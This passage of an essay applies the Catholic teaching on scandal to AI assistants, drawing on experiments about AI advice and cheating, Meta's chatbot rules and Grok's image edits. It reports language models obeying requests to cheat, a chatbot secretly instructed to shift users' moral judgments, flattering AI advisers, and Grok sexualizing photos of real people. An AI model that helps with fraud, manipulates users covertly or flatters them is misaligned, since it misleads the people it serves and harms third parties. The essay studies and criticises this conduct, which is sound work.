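Leib and colleagues ran one of the earliest experiments on AI advice and dishonesty. Their 1,817 participants each rolled a die in private and reported the result, knowing that the pay rose from 50p for a one to £3 for a six. Honest reports would average about 3.5. Before reporting, most participants read a short text advising them either to be honest or to lie. Other people had written some of these texts, and the rest came from GPT-J, a small language model that the experimenters had trained further on the human texts. The table shows the results for participants who did not know whether a person or the model had written their advice, and for those who got no advice.

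| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| Honest, from AI | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| Honest, from a person | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| Dishonest, from AI | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| Dishonest, from a person | 4.58 | 38.9% |

Dishonest advice made people lie more than they did with no advice, and honest advice had no detectable effect. Telling participants who had written the advice did not change either result. This is the clearest evidence that an AI's words can lead people into wrongdoing, though the wrongs were slight, since the dishonest advice raised the average claim by only about 30p.

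Afterwards, participants rated from 0 to 100 how common, appropriate and justifiable it was to report a higher number than they had rolled. Among people who knew the source of their advice, those who had read dishonest advice rated lying as more common than those who had read honest advice (76 against 67), more appropriate (34 against 26) and more justifiable (41 against 28). AI and human advice had similar effects on all three ratings. People who thought lying was common or justifiable also tended to report higher numbers, but their ratings of how appropriate it was did not further help predict what they reported.

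This fits the idea that "everyone does it" is an effective excuse. But participants gave these ratings after reporting their rolls, so some may have lied first and then decided that lying was common. They did not blame the adviser much, giving an average rating of about 28 on a scale from 0 (participant fully responsible) to 100 (adviser fully responsible).

GPT-J learned to give this advice by imitating the human advisers, so it is not surprising that the two kinds of text worked equally well. Current language models are far more capable than GPT-J. The human advisers had to write at least 50 words and could earn a £3 bonus if their reader followed the advice. The experiment shows how people respond to open persuasion to lie, which is much stronger than a passing cynical remark.

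### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, reports 13 experiments on people who have a machine lie for them. In the first, 597 participants had to report ten die rolls for a few cents each. Some did it themselves, and the rest instructed a machine in one of three ways.

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
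|---|---|
| Reporting each roll themselves | 95% |
| Writing a rule for every possible roll | about 75% |
| Choosing example reports for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, people could choose whether to use the machine, and the results were similar for those who did. Köbis and colleagues explain that a vague instruction lets people gain from a lie without stating it. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can avoid thinking about the lie, which is harder to do when writing a rule like "if the roll is a two, report a six".

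This is evidence of moral distance, because the machine only carried out instructions and never suggested that anyone cheat. But whoever designed the dial made fraud one end of an ordinary scale, with labels that do not mention lying. Grisez counts removing an impediment as one way of occasioning a sin, and having to spell out a lie was apparently an impediment for many of these people. A company that sold expense software with such a dial might therefore give scandal through its design, even if the software never produced any cynical text.

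Other experiments in the series tested whether agents would help people cheat. In one, 390 people wrote instructions for human and machine agents, who then reported the rolls for them. People asked both kinds of agent for dishonesty about equally often. When asked to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Human agents usually refused, though it cost them money. In a second task, people declared their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The machines followed about 60% of requests to declare nothing, still well above the human rate.

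All four models are now old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. The contrast with human agents will stay relevant longer. If the salesman asked a colleague to fake his log and she refused, he would lose her help and also learn that she thought it wrong. He gets no such correction from an assistant that obeys. Köbis and colleagues did not test whether people became more willing to cheat after a machine had obeyed them, so the experiments do not show that obedience leads anyone into wrongdoing.

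### Advice that changes judgments

Conversation can change what people consider wrong for longer than a few minutes. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings, and four with one that kept to neutral subjects. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if the rating was below it.

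When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests they did not notice the persuasion.

Some of this may be a statistical effect, because people who give an extreme rating once often give a more moderate one the next time. The neutral conversations are an imperfect check on this, since ratings of those acts started close to the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. If they are right, the experiment shows that a chatbot can lead people to change their moral judgments, but it doesn't show that someone who now thinks slightly better of nepotism will practice it. The experiment also shows that a chatbot can make people stricter, so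 its influence over moral judgment isn't enough reason to expect harm.

Teng and colleagues told their chatbot to persuade, and a chatbot without such instructions may have only a small effect on behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues gave people a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would donate to a malaria charity. Some first chatted with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. On average, they offered £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

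In the same experiment, 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person was inclined to do, compared with 47% of the human advisers. Participants also found the AI more trustworthy and convincing. So people can trust an agreeable adviser more without acting differently. But the experiment cannot rule out a modest effect, and it does not test wrongdoing, because keeping one's own prize money is not normally a sin.

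Maier and colleagues' results also complicate the idea that an assistant models an attitude of its own. When they asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to divide the money, it gave the charity the full £97 in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, almost the same as for the human advisers. The researchers think it had adapted to the people it was talking to. If so, a cynical salesman may hear his own cynicism repeated and mistake it for independent confirmation.

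Advice can also change how onlookers judge a wrong. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let participants spend their own money to punish people who had behaved selfishly. Compared with when there had been no advice, participants punished selfishness less if it followed selfish advice and more if it went against generous advice. The punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from a human or an AI. This is moral distance again, but now onlookers grant it to the wrongdoer. If the salesman's colleagues learn that an assistant told him to pad his log, they may be easier on him, and rounding up may come to look a little more normal in the office.

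### An experiment on cynical talk

No published study seems to have tested whether cynical talk from an AI leads people to do wrong. Unlike dishonest advice, a cynical remark contains no argument for a particular lie and only makes the lie seem unremarkable.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) reports an experiment that comes close to the right design. It compares AI agents whose peer said nothing with agents whose peer sent a message favouring either cheating or honesty. Overall, 62.9% cheated with a silent peer, 66.2% after the pro-cheating message and 55.7% after the pro-honesty one. Results varied widely between models. The two Claude models never cheated, and two others nearly always did. Among DeepSeek agents, 78.3% cheated with a silent peer, 98.3% after the pro-cheating message and 45.0% after the pro-honesty one.

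This is not evidence of scandal, because machines cannot sin, but people probably differ in the same way. Some would never pad a mileage log and others have already decided to, so a remark has the most influence on those who are wavering. An experiment that measured only the average effect could miss the effect on this group.

The tax task that Köbis and colleagues used would work well with human participants. Everyone would earn some money, estimate how much of it they would declare, and then complete the declaration. One group would do this alone, and four groups would use an assistant that gave identical practical help, so that any difference among those four came from its words. The assistant would make no comment to the first, joke about the taxman to the second, tell the third that everyone leaves something out, and tell the fourth that undeclared income takes money from the Red Cross.

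Comparing silent help with no assistant would show the effect of help without comment. Comparing the joke and the "everyone" remark with silent help would show what tone and attitude add. Some participants should say how common they think cheating is before they declare their income, because those who answer afterwards may be making excuses. All participants should declare their income again two weeks later, without the assistant, to show whether the influence lasts.

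If a passing remark had a quarter of the effect that open advice had in the die-rolling experiment, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. They would also face a moral problem, because they would deliberately give thousands of strangers an occasion to cheat a charity. Jackson and Williams used videos for a similar reason, since they thought it unethical to make participants ask a robot for something the participants believed to be immoral.

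## Influence on millions of people and on children

A colleague who tells the salesman that everyone rounds up can influence one office, but an assistant can make the same remark in thousands of offices and to teenagers who are still working out what counts as cheating. The Catechism discusses wide influence and vulnerable listeners in the three paragraphs after its definition of scandal.

### Authority, weakness and institutions

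In paragraph 2285, the Holy See teaches that scandal is graver when the person who causes it has authority or the person affected by it is weak. It is grave when it comes from people who "by nature or office" must teach and educate others, such as parents and schoolteachers. The paragraph quotes the saying about the millstone, and a footnote cites Paul's advice about the temple dinners in Corinth. The weak person in that advice was a convert who understood less than the other diners, so adults can also be weak in this sense.

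Paragraph 2286 adds that laws, institutions, fashion and opinion can provoke scandal. Those guilty of it include people who establish laws or social structures that lead to moral decline, business leaders "who make rules encouraging fraud", and people who manipulate public opinion against moral values. A business leader need not know the people he leads astray. He might set a sales target that nobody can reach honestly, and staff he has never met might forge signatures to reach it.

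The paragraph also condemns creating "social conditions that, intentionally or not," make it hard or practically impossible to keep the commandments. The phrase comes from *The Social Structure* (Pius XII, 1941), a radio broadcast of 1 June marking fifty years since *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of workers. Pius XII was explaining why the Church comments on economic life, and he did not mention scandal. He went on to discuss property, labour and the family. In his view, a secure right to material goods helps people carry out their moral duties.

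A joke about mileage logs does not come near making honesty "practically impossible", but a school where most pupils hand in essays written by an assistant might come closer. If the teachers grade on a curve, honest pupils get worse marks, and each new cheat pushes their marks down further. No single reply from the assistant created this situation, and perhaps nobody wanted it.

Reaching millions of people is not a fault in itself. Pius XII noted that other people were using radio as a weapon of war, but he thanked God for a "wonderful" instrument that let him speak to Catholics everywhere at once.

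### Structures of sin

John Paul II (1984) addresses the question of who is guilty when nobody intended a situation like the one in the school. He wrote *Reconciliatio et Paenitentia* when many Catholics were talking about "social sin", and he accepts the term in some senses. He grants that very large social evils almost always become anonymous, with causes that are hard to trace. But he rejects any use of the term that moves the blame from people to "the system". He argues that the "real responsibility" lies with individuals, because a situation or an institution cannot perform a moral act.

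He includes people who cause the evil or profit from it, and people who could have limited it but did not, out of laziness, fear or indifference. He also includes those who take refuge in "the supposed impossibility of changing the world". An AI executive belongs to this last group if he keeps a flattering assistant on the market because a competitor would only release a worse one.

Three years later, in *Sollicitudo Rei Socialis*, John Paul II (1987) called what such people build "structures of sin". Individuals set up these structures, strengthen them and make them hard to undo, and the structures then spread and become the source of further sins. He names two typical motives, the desire for profit and the thirst for power, each pursued "at any price". The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* (paragraph 1869) adds that such structures "lead their victims to do evil in their turn", which is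 close to a description of scandal.

John Paul II was writing about poverty and rival power blocs, but a market for flattering assistants could develop in the same way. One company trains its assistant on user approval because users like the result. Its competitors copy the method to keep their users, and investors come to expect the resulting growth. After a few years, a manager who wants a more honest assistant has to explain to his board why the company should lose customers. He did not start the practice, and his share of the blame may be small, but it grows if he never raises the matter.

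This also explains how conditions that arise "intentionally or not" can make someone guilty. Under this phrase, as with indirect scandal, guilt does not require a bad intention, but people are not guilty of results they could not have known about.

### Opinion and the collective imagination

No single body controls fashion and opinion, but some companies influence them more than others. In paragraph 133 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV writes that people with great technological and economic resources can influence what large numbers of people believe about humanity, the family and God. He adds in paragraph 135 that communication creates a culture as well as transmits information, because the images and stories that circulate online direct people's desires and daily choices. In paragraph 136, he concludes that those who control digital platforms can present "a particular vision of reality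 as desirable".

These paragraphs are mainly about platforms and media, where many people see the same post. *Towards Full Presence*, a Vatican reflection on social media from the Dicastery for Communication, describes a more private kind of influence. Automated systems choose what each user sees, so no two people see the same thing, and what they see tends to confirm what they think. The Dicastery warns that these systems sometimes encourage extreme behaviour.

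A conversation with an assistant is more private still. If a newspaper columnist wrote that everyone pads their expenses, other columnists could reply. When an assistant tells a hundred thousand people the same thing in separate conversations, nobody outside the company may notice that the answer is common. Opinion could therefore shift without public argument.

The Catechism's "manipulators of public opinion" presumably want to change what people think, so a company that only wants its assistant to sound relaxed is not one of them. It may still be guilty of scandal under paragraph 2287, which covers anyone who uses power in a way that leads others to do wrong. A separate question is whether a few companies should choose moral attitudes for everyone, even if they choose well.

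### How far people trust AI moral advice

Nobody has appointed an assistant to teach morals, so it has no authority by nature or office. A product that does a teacher's work is an exception. If a school gives its pupils a tutoring assistant, the school and the supplier take on part of a teacher's duty, and paragraph 2285 applies to them with little adjustment.

Other assistants have authority only because people trust them. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* (2026) reports a poll by the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, in which more than half of the adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than friends or family. Kim's South Korean news report *사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* (2026) describes a survey of 1,110 young job seekers. Of these, 70% had confided in an AI, and 76%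 of those said they had acted on its advice. Asked where they turn first with a worry, 31% said a friend, 26% an AI and 18% their family.

These surveys cover every kind of personal problem, and most advice about a career or a break-up does not lead anyone into sin, so research on moral questions is more relevant. DeSteno (2026), in *People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI*, reports studies led by Helen Zheng and Liane Young in which more religious people were more likely to see chatbots as having moral authority. They also asked chatbots for moral guidance more often, even after the researchers controlled for how readily each person seeks moral advice from anyone. The doctrine of scandal is meant above all to protect believers, and this evidence suggests they may be more exposed than secular people.

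People trust AI more to check whether someone has followed existing moral rules than to make moral decisions. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), preference for an AI averaged 46.9 for checking and 34.5 for deciding among 302 participants. In explaining their views, participants mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, especially when its task was checking. The salesman who asks an AI whether he may round up his mileage is asking for such a check, and he may take the answer "everyone rounds up" as he would take an auditor's ruling.

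The belief about motives is only partly true. An assistant gets no share of the salesman's expenses, but the company that trained it may want him to renew his subscription. In paragraph 100, Leo XIV says three things about personal use need careful thought: how easily people get results, how well the system imitates human conversation, and the "impression of objectivity" its answers give. The impression of objectivity matters most for authority, because people make allowances for an adviser's bias when they can see it. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called a flattering AI fair and made no such allowance.

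Maier and colleagues found something similar in their donation experiment. Participants rated the AI advisers about nine-tenths of a standard deviation more trustworthy than the human ones, a large difference. The AI advisers wrote about eight times as many words and gave reasons for their recommendations far more often, so they may have earned some of this trust. But with both kinds of adviser, participants who thought the adviser agreed with them more also thought it less manipulative, so flattery can apparently make an adviser seem more honest.

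High trust did not change how much people donated, so trust alone does not prove influence. But trust is enough to bring a company under paragraph 2285 of the Catechism if the company invites it. A firm that advertises its assistant as a wise friend for difficult decisions claims an authority that the maker of a spreadsheet program does not, which makes a careless moral remark from the assistant worse.

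### Children and AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports on an 11-country survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organization, in which more than a third of adolescents and young adults said they had one. Most of those who had one said it was easier to open up to than certain friends or family members. US Senator Markey's *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots* cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once. The first figure includes people over 18 and the second includes teenagers who tried a companion only once, so neither gives the number of minors who regularly confide in one.

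Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl tells her AI companion that she is going to share a classmate's private messages so that nobody will invite the classmate to a party. The companion replies that everyone does this at her age. An adult might recognize this as a poor excuse, but the girl is more likely to be swayed because she has less experience to judge it by, badly wants to belong, and treats the companion as a friend. This is why the Catechism treats scandal given to the weak as graver.

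In paragraph 141, Leo XIV lists dangers that young people meet online, including pornography, violence and "proposals that normalize risky behavior". He is writing mainly about phones and social media, but the companion's reply fits the last description. He also says that early and unsupervised use can harm sleep, attention and emotional control. These are injuries rather than sins, though a tired and lonely child may be easier to lead astray.

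The distinction matters for the largest legal case so far. In August 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The agreement settled claims by 47 American states over teenagers' addiction to social media. The case did not concern chatbots, and addiction is mainly a harm to the teenager. But the settlement shows that states will hold a company accountable for how its product affects children in general, without tracing each child's injury to one post.

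Adults can also be weak enough to take scandal. Commenting on the millstone passage, Aquinas quotes Jerome's remark that the "little one" takes scandal, while the mature do not. He uses "mature" to mean people so firmly attached to God that other people's bad conduct does not unsettle them. Few users of any product would meet that standard late at night after a quarrel. A human adviser can often see when someone is in a bad state and choose his words accordingly, but a company that releases one assistant to everybody has to expect that weak people will be using it at every hour.

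### Meta's chatbot rules

One of the Catechism's examples of scandal is a business leader who makes rules that encourage fraud. Meta wrote rules for its chatbots, and Reuters reported their contents in August 2025. Willison (2025), in *15th August 2025*, quotes Reuters' description of the document, which had more than 200 pages and told staff and contractors what chatbot behaviour to accept when building and training the company's AI. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025) reports that the rules let a chatbot hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child, give false medical information, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

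Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had approved the document, according to Fudzilla's *Meta’s AI rules allowed bots to flirt with kids* (2025). Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* reports that Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Meta called the examples involving children erroneous and contrary to its policy, and changed those parts of the document. Markey complains that Meta did so only because of Reuters.

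When people use a document to decide which replies a model may learn to give, marking a reply as acceptable makes the model more likely to produce it. Because its rules permitted these replies without requiring them, Meta could say that it had encouraged nothing, but that defence would be stronger if the rules had governed employees' own conduct.

It is less clear that the rules led anyone into sin. False medical information can injure a patient without making him do wrong. A child who answers a chatbot's romantic message has probably not sinned either, and the wrong is what adults have allowed a product to do to the child. The conversation might teach the child that such attention is normal, which would make it easier for an adult to exploit him or her. That would be a grave harm, but most of it would not be scandal. The term fits better when an older child learns to treat other people the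 same way.

The permission about race is a closer match. Someone who asks for help arguing that Black people are less intelligent may already feel contempt, and a fluent argument can strengthen it and give him something to repeat. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor quoted in Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), was puzzled that Meta would allow this. She distinguished a platform that lets a user post troubling material from one that produces it. The theology has a similar distinction. A company that leaves up a user's racist post may give scandal by omission, if it had a duty to remove the post, while a company whose chatbot writes the argument is much closer to having said it.

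John Paul II thought that the causes of large social evils are hard to identify. Written rules are an exception because somebody signed them. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, US Senator Hawley (2025) demanded every draft of Meta's 200-page chatbot rules and asked who had approved them and how long they had been in force. A confessor would need to know much the same, though each person's guilt would also depend on which parts of the rules they had read.

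### Grok's images

The second case, around the start of 2026, involved no published rule. Users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexualized images. Most of the people pictured were women, and some were minors. Grok often posted the results publicly under the original photograph. The company first limited the feature on X to paying subscribers, then announced it would block such edits of real people for everyone.

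A man who asks for such an image has already chosen to do wrong, so the help he gets is mostly cooperation in his sin. But many of these users could not have made the images themselves, and others would not have gone to the trouble. Grok removed those impediments, which Grisez counts as a way of occasioning sin. The public replies also showed anyone scrolling past that people were making these requests as a joke and that the chatbot was granting them within minutes. Grok had made this fashion possible, and paragraph 2286 of the Catechism says that fashion can provoke scandal.

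A feature that does something for everyone who asks works much like a rule permitting it. Executives who did not foresee the use could plead ignorance only until complaints arrived. After that, they were deciding whether to let it continue. Limiting the feature to subscribers would have reduced the number of images and made abusers easier to trace through their payments, but it also meant that for a few days the company was selling access to a tool it knew people were using to humiliate others. This is a clearer example of paragraph 2286 than Meta's rules about children, because the people led into wrongdoing included adults who knew what they were doing.

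### How small effects add up

Both cases were flagrant. A passing cynical remark affects any one person far less, but an assistant can repeat it very often. The following calculation is only an illustration, since all four of its assumptions are invented.

| Step | Assumption | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Use one assistant | 100 million | 100,000,000 |
| Mention a wrong they have not yet decided to do | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
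| Get a reply that makes it look ordinary | 1 in 20 | 50,000 |
| Do it because of the reply | 1 in 100 | 500 |

Five hundred a week is 26,000 a year. If the last assumption is ten times too high, the total is 2,600, and if such remarks have no effect, it is zero. That assumption matters most because researchers know least about it.

The effect would be hard to measure in an experiment. Suppose 20% of people would pad a claim without the remark and 21% would do so after hearing it. Researchers would need about 25,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Maier and colleagues had roughly 150 in each group, and their published ranges mean the AI could plausibly have lowered the average donation by as much as £10 or raised it by as much as £1. They note that even small differences in advice could change how generously a whole population gives. A company therefore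 cannot conclude from a null result in a small trial that its assistant is harmless.

The same multiplication applies to good replies. In the table, 950,000 people a week mention a wrong and get a better reply. If that reply dissuaded one in a hundred of them, it would prevent 9,500 wrongs, far more than the 500. This is possible, though honest advice had no detectable effect in Leib and colleagues' dice experiment. Preventing those wrongs would be a reason to keep the assistant, but not the bad replies, since the company could remove them.

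The table counts only acts. John Paul II also worried about what he called the loss of the sense of sin, which is harder to count. He wrote in 1984 that one of its causes is that people accept moral standards set by general consensus even when their own consciences object. Someone who hears many times that everybody cheats may stay honest but stop thinking that cheating is wrong. The lasting shift in moral judgments that Teng and colleagues found gives this idea only limited support, because it did not extend to views on how the acts should be punished.

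### Whether numbers make a slight fault grave

A defender of the company could accept the total of 26,000 and still deny that it matters much. Most of those people padded a claim by a few pounds, which is a slight sin, and leading someone into a slight sin is usually a slight sin too. On this view, the number of people makes the harm larger but not different in kind.

The texts give the defender some support. John Paul II repeats the conditions for mortal sin, and the number of people affected is not one of them. Under paragraph 2285, scandal is graver when the people who cause it have authority or the people scandalized are weak, and the paragraph does not mention numbers either.

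Catholic moralists add small amounts together when they judge theft. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the opinion that someone who has stolen a large sum through small thefts has no grave duty to give it back. But stolen money forms a single sum, and the thief is richer by all of it. Sins do not combine in this way, so if a thousand people each tell a small lie, none of them has told a grave lie.

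The defender is right about numbers alone, but a large audience also contains many different people. A man who jokes about free money to one friend may reasonably expect the friend to add a mile or two to his mileage log. When an assistant makes the joke to 50,000 people a week, somebody will invent a year of journeys or use the same excuse to empty a charity's account. If only one in 500 of the resulting wrongs were grave, there would still be 52 grave ones a year, so the company can't claim that it risked only slight sins.

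Contempt for a neighbour's spiritual welfare can make even unintended scandal mortal, so the number also matters in judging a refusal to change. A clerk who makes one cynical joke may not have thought about its effect, but an executive who has seen an estimate of 26,000 a year and keeps the jokes because users enjoy them has made a deliberate choice. The defender's argument is strongest for a developer who had no such estimate and no reason to look for one.

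### Whether each user stays free

Each of the 500 people in the last row of the table made their own decision, as does everyone who takes scandal, but this does not excuse those who give scandal. With large numbers, the company can instead argue that because its users are free, it cannot know that any of them will sin, so the total is only a forecast.

But companies rely on such forecasts all the time, which fits the Jesuits' comparison with dice. A subscription company predicts how many customers will cancel next month and budgets accordingly. If it can treat those free choices as predictable, it can do the same with choices that affect its customers' honesty.

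People are not equally free, either. The user in the company's argument resembles Aquinas's mature believer, who hears bad advice and is unmoved. The fourteen-year-old's age and wish to belong make it harder for her to resist, which also makes her less guilty if she shares the messages. The charge of scandal can still apply, even if her lesser guilt means there is less sin to lead her into. She probably knows that what she is doing is unkind, so she is free enough to do wrong, and whoever encourages her has exploited her weakness. If a child is too young to sin, the company would have to answer for harm or neglect instead of scandal.

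The girl's parents may also be at fault if they never looked at the app. But Leo XIV, in paragraph 142, wants legislators to hold service providers accountable instead of leaving the whole burden of control to families. He writes that parents on their own can hardly resist businesses that make money from attention.

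## When a reply that may lead to wrong is still permitted

Catholic moralists do not require people to avoid everything that might lead someone else to sin. Henry Davis, whom Nairn quotes in Health Progress, wrote that if people always had to prevent one another's sins, "life in the world would be impossible". A company could keep its assistant from leading anyone astray by having it refuse every request that might end badly, but it would then have to turn away a nurse who asks about overdoses and a novelist who needs a villain. For this reason, the argument about AI outputs has a fifth premise, that no sufficient reason excuses the output.

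### What Aquinas would give up

In articles 7 and 8 of his question on scandal, Aquinas asks what a person must give up to keep someone else from sinning. He rules out active scandal at the start because it involves some wrong, so nobody should commit it for any reason. The articles therefore concern only people who are doing something right, or at least harmless, and who see that someone may sin because of it.

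Whether a person must hold back a good act depends on why someone else would fall into sin because of it. If the cause is malice, as with the Pharisees, Aquinas says to ignore it. If the cause is ignorance or weakness, he says the person should do the act out of sight or put it off until he has explained it, provided the delay brings no immediate danger. Aquinas thinks that anyone who still takes scandal after the explanation is probably acting from malice, so there is no more reason to hold back. This seems too quick, because a child may hear an explanation without following it. An assistant often can't tell whether the person typing is a child.

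Someone with a duty to teach must never "suppress the truth and teach error" to avoid scandal. But he should fit his teaching to "the requirements of times and persons", so he can choose when to speak and how much to explain. If a teenager asked an assistant about cannabis and it told him that one cannabis cigarette causes madness, it would be teaching error, even if the lie kept him from smoking. It could answer his question accurately without describing which kinds people enjoy most.

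Aquinas also considers whether to commit a small sin to save someone else from a great one. Some theologians had said yes, but he thinks this is a contradiction, because an act that someone ought to do is not a sin. Circumstances can still change what an act is. Idle talk, for example, is a venial sin, but the same words spoken for a good reason are not idle. So a joke that would be wrong in a reply about a false expense claim might be the right way to keep a furious man talking until he calms down.

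In Article 8, Aquinas says that an owner should sometimes give up his property for the sake of the weak, unless he can remove the scandal in some other way, such as by an admonition. The owner need not give way to the malicious, because that would encourage them to plunder. Someone who holds goods in trust, as bishops hold Church property, must never give them up because of scandal. Aquinas cites Thomas Becket, who demanded Church property back even though the king took scandal from it.

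An AI executive cannot defend an assistant that praises bad plans by saying that he holds the company's revenue in trust for its shareholders and so may not sacrifice it to protect weak users. Such praise is active scandal, which Aquinas has already excluded. The argument has a little more force for a harmless feature that some users misunderstand. But Aquinas was thinking of prelates and public authorities, whose duty to the common good goes well beyond a duty to investors. He also points out that Paul offered to give up only one kind of food. A company can likewise switch off one feature for teenagers and keep selling the rest.

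### A just cause

The Catholic Encyclopedia permits asking someone for a thing he will probably sin in granting, if the thing is innocent in itself and the asker has a serious reason. A judge may demand an oath from a witness who will probably commit perjury, because the common good requires the oath and the witness could tell the truth. A man who needs money and can find no other lender may go to a usurer, although he expects to pay an unjust rate, because the usurer could charge a fair one.

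A judge may ask for an oath even when he thinks perjury more likely than not, so a high chance of sin does not by itself make the request wrong. Likewise, a developer who knows that some users will misuse an honest answer is not guilty for that reason alone.

The encyclopedia applies a similar rule to other innocent acts. A person may have to give up such an act if someone else will take it as an occasion of sin, unless he has a sufficient reason for it. He must also avoid scandalizing the weak if he can do so easily. Nairn's fuller test for Catholic hospitals requires that the act be good or morally indifferent, that it truly benefit others and not merely the hospital, and that there seem to be no less harmful way to achieve the benefit.

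The requirement to look for a less harmful way is the hardest for a software company to meet. A hospital may find only one partner able to provide a service that poor patients need, but a software company can often get the same benefit from a slightly different reply, and the change may take little effort. To defend a reply, the company therefore has to ask whether another would have done as much good with less risk, and not only whether this one did more good than silence.

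### Facts about a drug

Suppose someone asks an assistant what MDMA, the drug in ecstasy pills, does to the heart. The question could come from a nurse, a worried mother or a man who is going to a party on Saturday. An accurate answer is good in itself and looks no more like approval than a page in a medical textbook does. If the man reads it and then takes the drug, he has taken an occasion that nobody gave him. (Some users would deny that taking it is a sin at all, which is a problem for the third premise.)

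Aquinas gives another reason to answer. He counts instructing the ignorant as a work of mercy, and he thinks the need of the person who doesn't know can make it a duty. If a user's friend has collapsed and the user asks what an overdose looks like, refusing could itself be a wrong, and the people who designed the assistant to refuse might be guilty of it.

The answer should still suit the person. If a girl mentions that she is fourteen and that an older boy has offered her a pill, the answer should first tell her that it is dangerous and that she can say no. Developers already make some allowance for age. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarified how its models should conduct "relational interactions" with teenagers.

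### Safer use for someone who will take it anyway

Suppose the man has bought his pills and asks how to take them with less risk. Much of the best advice involves no evil, such as staying with a sober friend, not driving home, and calling an ambulance if anyone becomes confused or very hot. Telling him to take one pill instead of three is harder to justify, because Catholic teaching regards taking even one as wrong.

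Moralists have long disagreed about whether one may advise a man set on a great crime to commit a lesser one instead. The Catholic Encyclopedia calls the permissive view "probable", which in moral theology means that good reasons or respected authorities support it, and adds that people may follow it in practice. The reasoning is that such advice is really advice not to commit the greater evil.

Those who accept the opinion disagree about whether the adviser's words or the circumstances must show that he recommends the lesser evil only because it is less. Some require this, while others think his intention is enough. The stricter version suits an AI assistant better, because the user cannot see what the developers intended, and if Catholic teaching about machines is right, the model intends nothing. One sentence would be enough, such as "The safest thing is not to take any, but one is less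 dangerous than three."

All this assumes that the man has made up his mind. A user who asks "Should I try it?" has not, and telling him what a beginner should take would introduce him to the drug. Nairn blurs this distinction when he writes that it is not scandal if someone is "already inclined to do evil", because the sentence he quotes from Davis in support is about a person "already determined to sin". A friendly reply is most likely to sway people who are only inclined to a sin.

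An assistant usually has only the user's word that he will act anyway. Some users will lie, and they then bear much of the blame. But if a developer finds that its assistant will recommend a dose to anyone who adds "I'll do it anyway", the developer can no longer treat that phrase as evidence that the user is determined.

If a man has decided to injure one person, the encyclopedia does not permit steering him towards a lesser injury to someone else, except in unusual circumstances. Suppose the man with the pills means to drive home after the party. The assistant could urge him to take a taxi, but it could not suggest avoiding the main road by driving through a housing estate, because that would endanger people who were otherwise safe.

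### A novel with a persuasive villain

Suppose a novelist asks an AI for a speech in which a con man convinces a young clerk that taking money from the firm isn't stealing. The speech has to be persuasive, or the clerk will just look stupid. Read on its own, it is an argument for theft, but it is evil only in appearance, and a serious novel can be a sufficient reason for writing it. Readers who watch the clerk give in may later notice when they make the same excuses.

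The assistant should still look for a less harmful way to help. The speech has to persuade the clerk, but it doesn't need to include a method of embezzlement that would work. Adding a paragraph at the end on why theft is wrong would be a poor precaution, because it would be useless in the novel and would treat the novelist as a suspect. The novelist can explain that elsewhere in the book, for instance by showing what becomes of the clerk.

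Some people will come across the speech without the book. If one of them takes it for sincere advice and steals, this is scandal of the weak, and a note that the speaker is a fictional crook would probably have prevented it. Another reader may know where the speech comes from and still quote it to justify what he wanted to do. His scandal is pharisaical, and writers don't have to stop writing villains because of it. Someone who posts the speech as proof that the company promotes theft may be angry, but he has not taken scandal in the theological sense.

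### A plan to deceive a spouse

A man asks for a message telling his wife that he will be at a conference this weekend. He mentions that he will really be with a colleague he is sleeping with. The message would be a lie to conceal adultery, so it is wrong in itself and no reason can excuse it. The opinion about lesser evils doesn't apply, because he isn't asking how to do less wrong and a convincing alibi would make the affair easier.

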